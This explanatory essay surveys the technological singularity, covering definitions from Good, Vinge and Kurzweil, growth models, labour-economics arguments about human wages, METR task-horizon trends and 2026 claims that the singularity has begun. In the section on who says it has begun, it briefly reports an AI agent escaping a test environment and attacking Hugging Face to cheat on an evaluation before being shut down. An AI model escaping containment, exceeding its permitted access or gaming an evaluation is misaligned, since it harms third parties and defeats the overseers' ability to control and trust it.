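# The technological singularity and whether people would become economically superfluous

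## What the singularity is, and what it means to be economically superfluous

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and drives change faster than people can follow. The idea raises the questions of whether machines will surpass people and, if they do, what economic value people would have when machines could do the mental work, and perhaps the physical work too.

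Both questions are older than the personal computer. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) raised them on a single page of *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined engineers starting with a machine that had about the potential intelligence of a small lizard. A much larger budget would buy the equivalent of a human baby, and a little more money would buy a baby Newton. The engineers would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected this to lead to an "explosive development in science". He also expected unemployment, because the machines would design efficient low-grade robots as well. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

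### Four definitions, 1958 to 2005

The word "singularity" goes back to *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam left unclear which of them chose the word. Both would have known "essential singularity" as a mathematical term for a point near which a function takes almost every possible value. The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. Von Neumann's own essay, *Can We Survive Technology*, published in Fortune magazine in 1955, traced a coming crisis to an industrial revolution that was running out of geographical and political room, not to thinking machines.

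Good (1965) brought machines into the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition.

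Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, shifted the emphasis from the machine to people's ability to forecast. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge compared people with animals, which mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works. People can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such simulations faster still would open a comparable gap over people, who have no good way of forecasting what would happen after that. He saw an early sign of this among science fiction writers, who had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present.

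Vinge allowed for several routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, a very close link between person and machine, or biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He took von Neumann's remark to be about ordinary technical progress, but considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

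Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, gave the idea its most popular form in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His singularity is a period of change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life and completes a merger of people with their machines. He put it at about 2045. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, sets out the book's economic argument. Incomes grow mainly because labour productivity grows, which happens mainly because technology improves. AI research is intellectual work done by people, so an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all such work, could improve itself. Kurzweil's merger complicates the question of what people would be worth, since a worker who is part machine is not obviously competing with machines.

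### A loop, a horizon and a trend

These definitions mix three ideas, and people who argue about the singularity often mean different ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, sorted the ideas into schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school, whose core claim is that intelligence produces technology, which can in turn improve intelligence. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress would then surge to superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, before reaching any physical limit.

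Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, from beyond which no information returns. Its core claim is that minds smarter than human ones would make the future different in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, just as you couldn't know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move unless you played as well as it does.

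Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up, while people expect only about as much change in their lifetimes as they have already seen. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. This view doesn't require a machine that repeatedly improves itself, or a point beyond which the future can't be predicted.

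The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky noted, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast for 2099 that extends today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both the strong event horizon, which rules out forecasts, and the strong intelligence explosion, in which faster minds would outpace the old trend. Critics count this conflict against the whole idea, but distinguishing the claims is still useful. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, he added that it was part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is a claim about accelerating change, and it doesn't commit him to an intelligence explosion or an event horizon.

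### When growth itself accelerates

Economists use "singularity" in their own sense, to mean runaway growth in output. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) defined it as unbounded growth and, for practical purposes, set the threshold at more than 20% a year, a rate at which output doubles in under four years. The Industrial Revolution lifted world growth from near zero to a little over 2% a year, according to Trammell and Korinek in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. Their survey of growth models found that AI's possible effects range from slower or even negative growth to infinite output in finite time.

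One kind of growth, easily confused with exponential growth, produces infinite output in finite time.

Exponential growth has a constant rate. A quantity that grows by 5% a year doubles roughly every 14 years and is about 2.7 times as large after 20. It eventually gets very large, but it is finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity. Suppose a quantity x grows according to dx/dt = kx². Dividing by x shows that the growth rate is kx, so a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. If x = 1 at the start and k = 0.05, growth begins at 5% a year. The solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.05t), which grows without bound as t approaches 20 years, where the denominator reaches zero.

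| Year | Constant 5% a year | Rate rises with the quantity | Growth rate in the rising case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 2.00 | 10% |
| 15 | 2.08 | 4.00 | 20% |
| 19 | 2.53 | 20 | 100% |
| 20 | 2.65 | infinite | infinite |

This happens because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. The two columns are hard to tell apart for the first five years, so a singularity would be difficult to recognise from early data.

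A third case lies between these two. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) distinguishes a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a particular date. A growth rate that starts at 5% and doubles every decade would be Type I, reaching 10% after ten years, 20% after twenty and 160% after fifty. The table's rising column is Type II. For growth of the form dA/dt = A^(1+φ), starting from A₀, the paper gives the date as 1/(φA₀^φ), which exists only if φ is greater than zero. At φ = 0, growth is exponential. Aghion, Jones and Jones read Vinge as predicting a Type II event and Kurzweil, who gives the date 2045, as expecting Type I.

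No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so at least one assumption behind a Type II formula has to fail by the date the formula gives. A great deal could happen before then. Whether machines that improve machines would follow such a curve depends largely on the value of φ.

### What a person's work is worth

Fast growth does not settle what happens to wages. That depends on a few ideas from ordinary economics.

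Marginal product is the extra output gained from one more worker or machine. If a bakery with three bakers makes 300 loaves a day and a fourth baker raises that to 360, the fourth baker's marginal product is 60 loaves a day. If a loaf is worth a dollar after the cost of flour and fuel, the owner gains by hiring the fourth baker at any wage below $60 a day, and competition between bakeries pushes the wage up towards that figure. Neither the baker's effort nor the importance of bread affects this calculation.

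The labour share is the fraction of income that people receive for their work. Those 360 loaves bring in $360, and four bakers earning $60 each take home $240, so the labour share is two thirds. The rest goes to whoever owns the ovens. A country's labour share is calculated the same way, using national income instead of the bakery's.

Machines can be substitutes for workers or complements to them. An appliance that kneads, shapes and bakes without help is a substitute for a baker. A larger oven is a complement, because it lets each baker make more bread and so makes a baker worth more. Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution between two inputs. In Nordhaus's model, if machines keep growing more plentiful while the number of workers stays fixed, the machines' share of income grows when the elasticity is above one, and the scarce workers' share grows when it is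 below one.

A lawyer who types twice as fast as her assistant has an absolute advantage at typing as well as at law, but she should still leave the typing to the assistant. An hour of typing costs her an hour of legal work worth, say, $300, while the assistant needs two hours for the same pages and gives up perhaps $50 of other work. Because the assistant gives up less, economists say the assistant has a comparative advantage at typing. Comparative advantage is the usual reason for thinking that people could go on trading with machines that do everything better. It implies that both sides can gain from a trade at some price, but not that the price would be enough for a person to live on.

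The last term is the subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a person can live. If food, a room and the bus cost a fruit picker $40 a day, the picker's subsistence wage is $40 a day. A farm might have a job open at $30 a day, but the picker could not live on that wage.

### Four claims in one word

When writers say that people would become economically superfluous, they may be claiming any of the following:

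- No job exists: nobody would pay a person anything for any kind of work.
- Jobs exist, but the wage is too low to live on.
- Labour's share of national income falls towards zero.
- The economy would go on growing if everybody stopped working.

The claim that wages would be too low to live on is the one that matters to anyone without savings or an allowance, and it is the plain sense of "economically superfluous". The most drastic claim is that there would be no jobs at all, and it is the only one that implies all the others. If nobody would pay for any human work, wages and the labour share would be zero, and the economy would lose nothing of market value if people stayed at home.

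Wages can soar even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant number of workers, information technology that becomes 10% more productive each year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeds the range of his chart. The owners of capital end up with nearly all the income, yet by year 80 wages are rising by 200% a year, or tripling annually. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses Italians as an example. The rest of the world earns far more in total than Italians do, but Italians still earn more than they would if they were alone on the planet.

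Nordhaus's simulation does not quite fit his description of people after the singularity as superfluous in the sense that "they make no difference to economic performance". In the simulation, a worker's competitive wage triples every year, which means that the worker adds a rapidly growing amount to output, even as the labour share shrinks to nothing. Growth would continue without people, but they still have jobs and can live on their pay.

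In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reached a similar combination by a different argument. He assumed that some finite amount of compute, or computing power, can do any job a person does, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. In the long run, machines then do all the work that growth depends on. Total output becomes the sum of what compute and human work contribute, with human work valued at no more than the compute needed to replace it. People still earn a wage, because each hour of their work frees some compute for other uses, but growth comes only from compute. If everyone stopped working, output would drop once, by the amount their work contributed, and then keep growing.

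Restrepo's figures show how far the world is from that state and how small humanity's share of computing capacity could become. He put the economy's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a single brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Even on the low estimate, eight billion brains have several thousand times the capacity of all those computers. He cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴ for machines. Even on the high estimate for brains, humanity's total capacity would be about one part in 10²⁶ of that.

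A wage can be positive and still be too low to live on. Suppose that $3 of compute will translate a document that takes a human translator all day. No client will pay the translator more than $3 for the same result, and if food and a room cost $40 a day, the translator cannot live on that. Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than they were before AGI, because compute keeps a real price in his model. But nothing in the mechanism links any particular person's wage to the cost of staying alive.

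Even the positive wage depends on the assumption that a buyer who uses a person's work gives up nothing except the wage. Forethought gives the example of a human-driven taxi in a city full of better driverless ones. A passenger who prefers the driverless cars would turn down the human-driven one even if it were free, because the ride takes time. If enough human work became like that, there could literally be no jobs for people, and comparative advantage would not protect them.

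A high labour share can also mislead, because it doesn't show that people are well off or that the economy needs them. In a poor farming village with no machines and free land, nearly all income comes from work, yet the villagers may barely have enough to eat. The share can also be high in a very rich economy that hardly needs anyone. Forethought works through a case in which machine-made goods can give a person at most ten units of satisfaction, and things that only people can supply, such as live concerts, at most one. Once machine-made goods are abundant, doubling them again adds almost nothing, so people spend nearly all their income on one another's performances and labour's share climbs towards 100%. But the machines in this example can build more machines without human help, so their output would keep growing even if every musician retired. Forethought thinks the labour share will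 probably still fall towards zero, because of what else stays scarce.

The discussion so far treats people as a single group, but some may become superfluous while others do not. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) describes production as a chain with weak links. Computers invert matrices quickly, for example, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. While such links remain, growth depends on human work, though possibly the work of only a few people. Vinge expected something similar on the way to the singularity, with truly productive work becoming the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". The economy would then still need some people, but most could find that nobody would pay them enough to live on.

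## The case from engineering trends that machines are overtaking people

Many people who expect a singularity argue from measured trends. Computing has been getting cheaper for more than a century, and AI models have been completing longer tasks since 2019. They argue that if these trends continue, machines will surpass human ability. This argument holds only if the trends last long enough and the measurements reflect ability.

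### From Moore's law to accelerating returns

Moore's law concerns transistors, the tiny switches that computers use to calculate. In the mid-1970s Gordon Moore, then chairman of the chipmaker Intel, noted that the number of transistors engineers could fit on a chip doubled every 24 months. Smaller transistors also work faster, so computing power grew even faster than the number of transistors. Moore was describing a single technology, and he did not believe in a singularity.

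Hans Moravec, a roboticist, argued in a 1998 book that the growth had begun long before the chip. Older machines had no transistors to count, so the longer curve has to track how much calculation a given sum of money buys. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century. He used a scale on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line. His line bent upwards because computing power per dollar was doubling faster over time, every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

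Kurzweil explained the bend with his law of accelerating returns. Engineers use the best tools they have to make better ones, so each generation of technology speeds up work on the next. Cheaper computing also attracts more money, which speeds growth further. In his account, each method eventually reaches its limits and another takes over. He counted the integrated circuit as the fifth method, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor parts would be only a few atoms wide. In a later version of the chart, the seven newest machines are all Nvidia graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once. They kept the curve rising, but they are still integrated circuits, not a sixth method.

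Kurzweil also applied the law to technology as a whole. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, and that the 21st century would therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Doubling every decade would give just under 15,000 years, but Kurzweil's figure is higher because he expects the doubling time to shrink. This estimate is much shakier than the computing chart, because nobody has a unit for measuring technological progress.

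Kurzweil dates his AI forecasts by extrapolating the falling price of computing. In 1999 he forecast that $4,000 would buy as much computing power as one human brain in 2019, and that $1,000 would buy as much as a thousand brains in 2029. This implies that the price would fall 4,000-fold in ten years, halving about every ten months. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029 but puts the singularity at about 2045, because he reserves the word for the point when machine intelligence greatly exceeds that of all human brains together. He repeated both dates in 2024.

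Such dates depend heavily on how much computing a brain does. Restrepo's low and high estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, or ten doublings, so at one doubling a year the choice between them moves the date by ten years. The dates also depend on which trend the forecaster extends. Between 1986 and 2007, the world's general-purpose computing capacity per person doubled every 18 months, but its capacity to store information per person doubled only every 40 months. A machine as fast as a brain would also need software. Kurzweil expected engineers to get some of it by reverse-engineering the brain, but his chart does not measure progress on that work.

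### Sudden jumps in economic growth

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar forecast from economic history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divided human history into long eras of steady growth, separated by abrupt jumps to faster growth.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
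| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | about 3 weeks to 3 months | 60 to 250 times |

The last row divides 15 years by Hanson's speed-ups of 250 and 60, which gives doubling times of 22 days and three months. Hanson himself put the next doubling time somewhat lower, at between a week and a month. Even doubling every three months would make the economy sixteen times as large after a year. If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, he expected output to be doubling annually within three years of the first clear sign.

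Hanson thought that only a replacement for human labour, or a dramatic improvement in it, could cause such a jump. Farming, mining and energy each make up a few per cent of a rich economy, so even a huge advance in one of them would change the total very little. Wages, by contrast, make up about two thirds of income. His candidate for replacing labour was a computer simulation of a scanned human brain, which could be copied cheaply once the first was built. These machines would not have to be cleverer than people, so Hanson's argument does not depend on superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

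The weakness in Hanson's argument is that he had only two jumps to generalise from. His figure for hunter-gatherers comes from two population estimates rather than economic data. He assumed steady growth from 10,000 early humans about two million years ago to four million people when farming began. Hanson wrote that it would be foolish to confidently expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore existing patterns.

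Hanson's history fits badly with Kurzweil's law, which implies constant acceleration. World output grew at a fairly steady rate from 1950 to 2003, and Hanson found little support in the data for the idea that innovation had been accelerating. On Hanson's view, decades of steady growth are not evidence for or against a coming jump.

### Training, tasks and theorems by late 2026

Better training methods also improve AI, and Kurzweil's chart of computing power per dollar does not capture them. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by researchers at the research group Epoch AI and their co-authors, estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The standard was how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to how much useful work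 it can do.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures work more directly, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. Each AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster.

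| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, horizons have doubled about sixteen times in under eight years. The doublings have also come faster. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the doubling time at seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put it at 131 days for the period since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months by November. At that rate, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working year by mid-2028, rather than early 2030 at the original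 seven-month rate.

This growth has surprised even people who study it closely. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. She recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. By November, the record was at the upper end of her range.

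The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The uncertainty matters most for long tasks. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and later in the year it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

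Equal doublings on METR's chart can also represent very different amounts of improvement in the models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from three minutes to thirty than from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

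Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence, because nobody can time a human expert on a problem that no human has solved. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems, including some of the field's best-known conjectures. Earlier that year AI had contributed to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. These results show machines succeeding where generations of specialists had failed. The results don't form a trend that can be extrapolated, because open problems differ enormously in difficulty. They are also limited to a subject in which a proof is either right or wrong.

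### Who says the singularity has begun

In 2026 several leaders of technology companies announced that the singularity had arrived. They meant different things by the term, and all of them had money at stake.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok AI models, said so in January and again in July. In July he was replying to a post about recent advances. The post covered an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, who said that the agent was still pursuing a task people had given it and that OpenAI was able to shut it down. The incident is evidence of a failure of containment, but it provides little evidence about whether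 machines have overtaken people.

Altman made his announcement on a podcast on 25 July, according to Mapping Ignorance's reply, *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). He means a gradual change, during which people remain in control and daily life still feels normal. The claim is hard to test because almost any new ability would confirm it. His company, OpenAI, sells the models whose progress he was describing.

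Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors in August that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity". They conceded the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence was a surge in new businesses and those businesses' sales. Stripe earns more when its customers sell more. A boom in small companies could happen without any machine surpassing human intelligence.

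Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most detailed case in a lecture to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) describes the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. Clark cited the mathematical results, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, drugs in trials and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He added that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, and that AI was now contributing to its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports that last point, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

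Clark quoted Vinge, who thought superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, but Clark's own definition is easier to meet because it requires only very fast progress. His account also differs from Kurzweil's. Clark told his audience that research had been getting less productive for half a century, as countries hired more and more scientists to find each new idea, and that AI was now reversing this. Like Hanson, he was claiming a turning point, and a long record of exponential growth does not support that claim. The argument therefore depends on the examples from 2026, most of which show AI making discoveries or helping with them, not a higher rate of discovery across science as a whole.

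Clark acknowledged that he was both a narrator of AI's progress and one of the people causing it. Anthropic sold shares to the public the month after his lecture. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind and another interested party, spoke more cautiously on a Stanford University podcast, saying that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity".

### Objections to the curves

The physicist Theodore Modis argues that Kurzweil mistakes logistic curves for exponential ones. A logistic curve is S-shaped, starting out like an exponential but slowing as it nears a ceiling and then levelling off. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they are at 32 and 31, too close to tell apart by ordinary measurement. After ten years they are at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970.

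Kurzweil agrees that each method of computing follows such a path. His argument depends on a new method arriving each time an old one reaches its limits. This happened four times in the 20th century, but no law of physics guarantees that it will keep happening.

The same objection applies to task lengths. METR rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. The second reason justifies not forecasting a particular ceiling, but it does not show that there isn't one. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect slower growth. Developers had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Once that share is large, it cannot keep multiplying. The post predicted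 a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not appeared as of November 2026.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, objected in 2006 that exponential curves have no "knee", the bend at which growth seems to take off. Where the bend appears depends on how much of the curve the chart shows. On a chart of ten doublings, the line seems to shoot up around the eighth, but on a chart of twenty, the first ten look flat and the bend appears near the eighteenth. Kurzweil wrote of a "nearly vertical phase" of growth, though he conceded that the mathematics contains no break. The objection does not undermine his dates, because they depend on machines reaching a certain level. It is a bigger problem for anyone who dates the singularity to a particular month by pointing to an exponential trend. Hofstadter has since come much closer to expecting dramatic change soon, because of ChatGPT and later systems.

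Other critics objected to a second chart of Kurzweil's, which runs from the first living cells to the computer. It shows how long ago each milestone happened and how long the next one took, with both scales in powers of ten. The milestones fall roughly along a straight line, and the gaps shrink towards the present. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, pointed out that such a chart puts the singularity at "now" whenever somebody draws it, because the scale counts back from the present. The choice of events can also produce the straight line. If someone lists one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million and so on, every gap will be nine tenths of the earlier event's age, and the points will line up perfectly whatever the real pace of history.

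The biologist PZ Myers complained that Kurzweil had chosen many of the early evolutionary milestones arbitrarily. Kurzweil responded with milestones from 15 independent lists, which also fell along a straight line. This is a fair answer to the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but it doesn't answer Kelly's objection, because the people who compiled the lists were all looking back from roughly the same present, and recent events are easier to remember. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who found a similar pattern in notable events, warned that memory alone might create it. Modis instead counted forwards, and in 2021 he found no milestone comparable to the transistor or the Internet in the previous 20 years, when the exponential trend predicted five. His count came before ChatGPT and the mathematical results of 2026, so it needs to be redone.

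Kelly's objection does not apply to Kurzweil's computing chart or METR's chart, because both use calendar dates and fixed measurements. Myers's objection does apply to METR's chart, because somebody has to choose the tasks. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models' abilities had not changed. The tasks also have to be self-contained and scorable by software, which favours AI because developers can most easily train models on work that a computer can check.

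METR has tried to correct for this by adding longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models kept improving exponentially on some kinds of work but were weaker where they needed judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

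The gap looks much larger in data from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extended METR's trend with scores from other benchmarks and estimated that the best models of September 2026 should complete tasks of 26.7 hours 80% of the time. OpenAI's data on its own research work gave a figure 133 times smaller, or about 12 minutes, and Google's gave about 9 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the larger number is an extrapolation and the companies' records may include tasks that nobody could have completed. Anthropic, which may be ahead of both, has not published comparable data. But a factor of 133 is about seven doublings, so even at the pace of late 2026, the models would need two more years to reach 26.7 hours in ordinary research.

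## The case that the singularity is ill defined or unlikely

The trends in computing and task length show machines improving quickly, but they point to a singularity only if there is a definite state for them to reach. Some critics object that nobody has defined this state, and others that it is unlikely to come about. Some make both objections, which are hard to combine because calling an event unlikely requires some idea of what it would be.

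Soon after ChatGPT appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a conversation with Grady Booch, a software designer at IBM. Booch complained that the singularity was "sufficiently imprecise, filled with emotional and historic baggage" to make rational discussion hard, and that AGI was no better. He still forecast that AGI was "a few generations" away. Marcus, a critic of language models, expected it before the end of the century and pointed out that Booch hadn't fully defined his terms. Their forecasts differed partly because Booch was describing an artificial mind with consciousness and sentience, while Marcus required only an intelligence as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person's.

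### A word with too many meanings

The bolder definitions of the singularity contradict one another, and public use of the word in 2026 has been even looser. Stripe's founders called the term "fuzzy" in the same letter in which they announced that the singularity had arrived. According to the summary of VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), people are not yet in a "post-human Singularity", but "the threshold has clearly been crossed". Brian Jackson, the analyst who disputed Sam Altman's announcement, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Neither condition appears in Good's definition or in the economists'.

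Related terms are just as loosely defined. In September 2026 President Trump proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that people call frontier AI "super intelligence". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that such language distorts how people understand the systems and misdirects public concern. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies. The term covers chess programs, transcription software, protein prediction and chatbots, which she considers unrelated. This is a good reason not to treat progress in one of them as progress in all of them. It applies less to the language models of 2026, since a single model can write software, translate and prove theorems.

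A vague word can still refer to something real. Historians can't name the day the Industrial Revolution began, but it happened, and it changed how most people lived. Vagueness is a bigger problem for announcements like those of 2026, because nobody can show that an announcement is wrong if the speaker hasn't said what would count as a singularity.

### Whether intelligence is a single scale

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which machines could surpass humans. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy, for example, may be clever for a team that wants to win but stupid for one that wants to lose. Pinker concluded that there are "as many intelligences as there are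 goals and environments", and that the future would bring better and better gadgets rather than a singularity.

Pinker accepts that IQ tests measure a general factor in people, and another writer, Sarah Constantin, asked why that factor couldn't extend beyond the human range. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a second exchange with Aaronson, Pinker answered that the factor exists because people who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others. He compared it to an overall rating for cars. Cars with powerful engines often have good sound systems too, but no one could learn from the rating how an engine works or how to build a "supervehicle". Pinker added that if a very high score on IQ tests were enough, superintelligence would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

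Aaronson conceded that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and instead gave the example of a simulated Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than the real one. Given the physics known in 1904, it would reach special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. With similar copies of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, such machines would soon dominate intellectual life. Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas, including quantum physics, and that thinking a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster, because experiments would still take time. His reply points to limits on what such machines could achieve, but Aaronson only needed to show that people would recognise them as superintelligent.

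Pinker's argument also does not refute Good's definition, which requires a machine to be better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. That is a long list of comparisons and needs no common scale. The argument does rule out a single moment when machines overtake people. Machines passed people at arithmetic, chess and translation at different times, and Marcus likewise expects no "magic" day on which AGI arrives. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that researchers dispute the meaning of both "generality" and "intelligence", so it is unclear who would decide which activities belong on Good's list.

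### Tests that might settle the matter

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 puts a player in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. The higher score may better reflect how people use AI, since companies build tools around their models, but the lower one shows how much the perfect score depended on the adaptation. Neither score could establish that machines have surpassed people, because people can solve the whole test. Even a perfect score shows only that a machine has closed this particular gap, though a low score is good evidence that it lacks something people have.

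Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a much harder test in February 2026, in which a language model trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to discover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026), an essay from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes another version of the test, with a 1901 cutoff and special relativity as the target.

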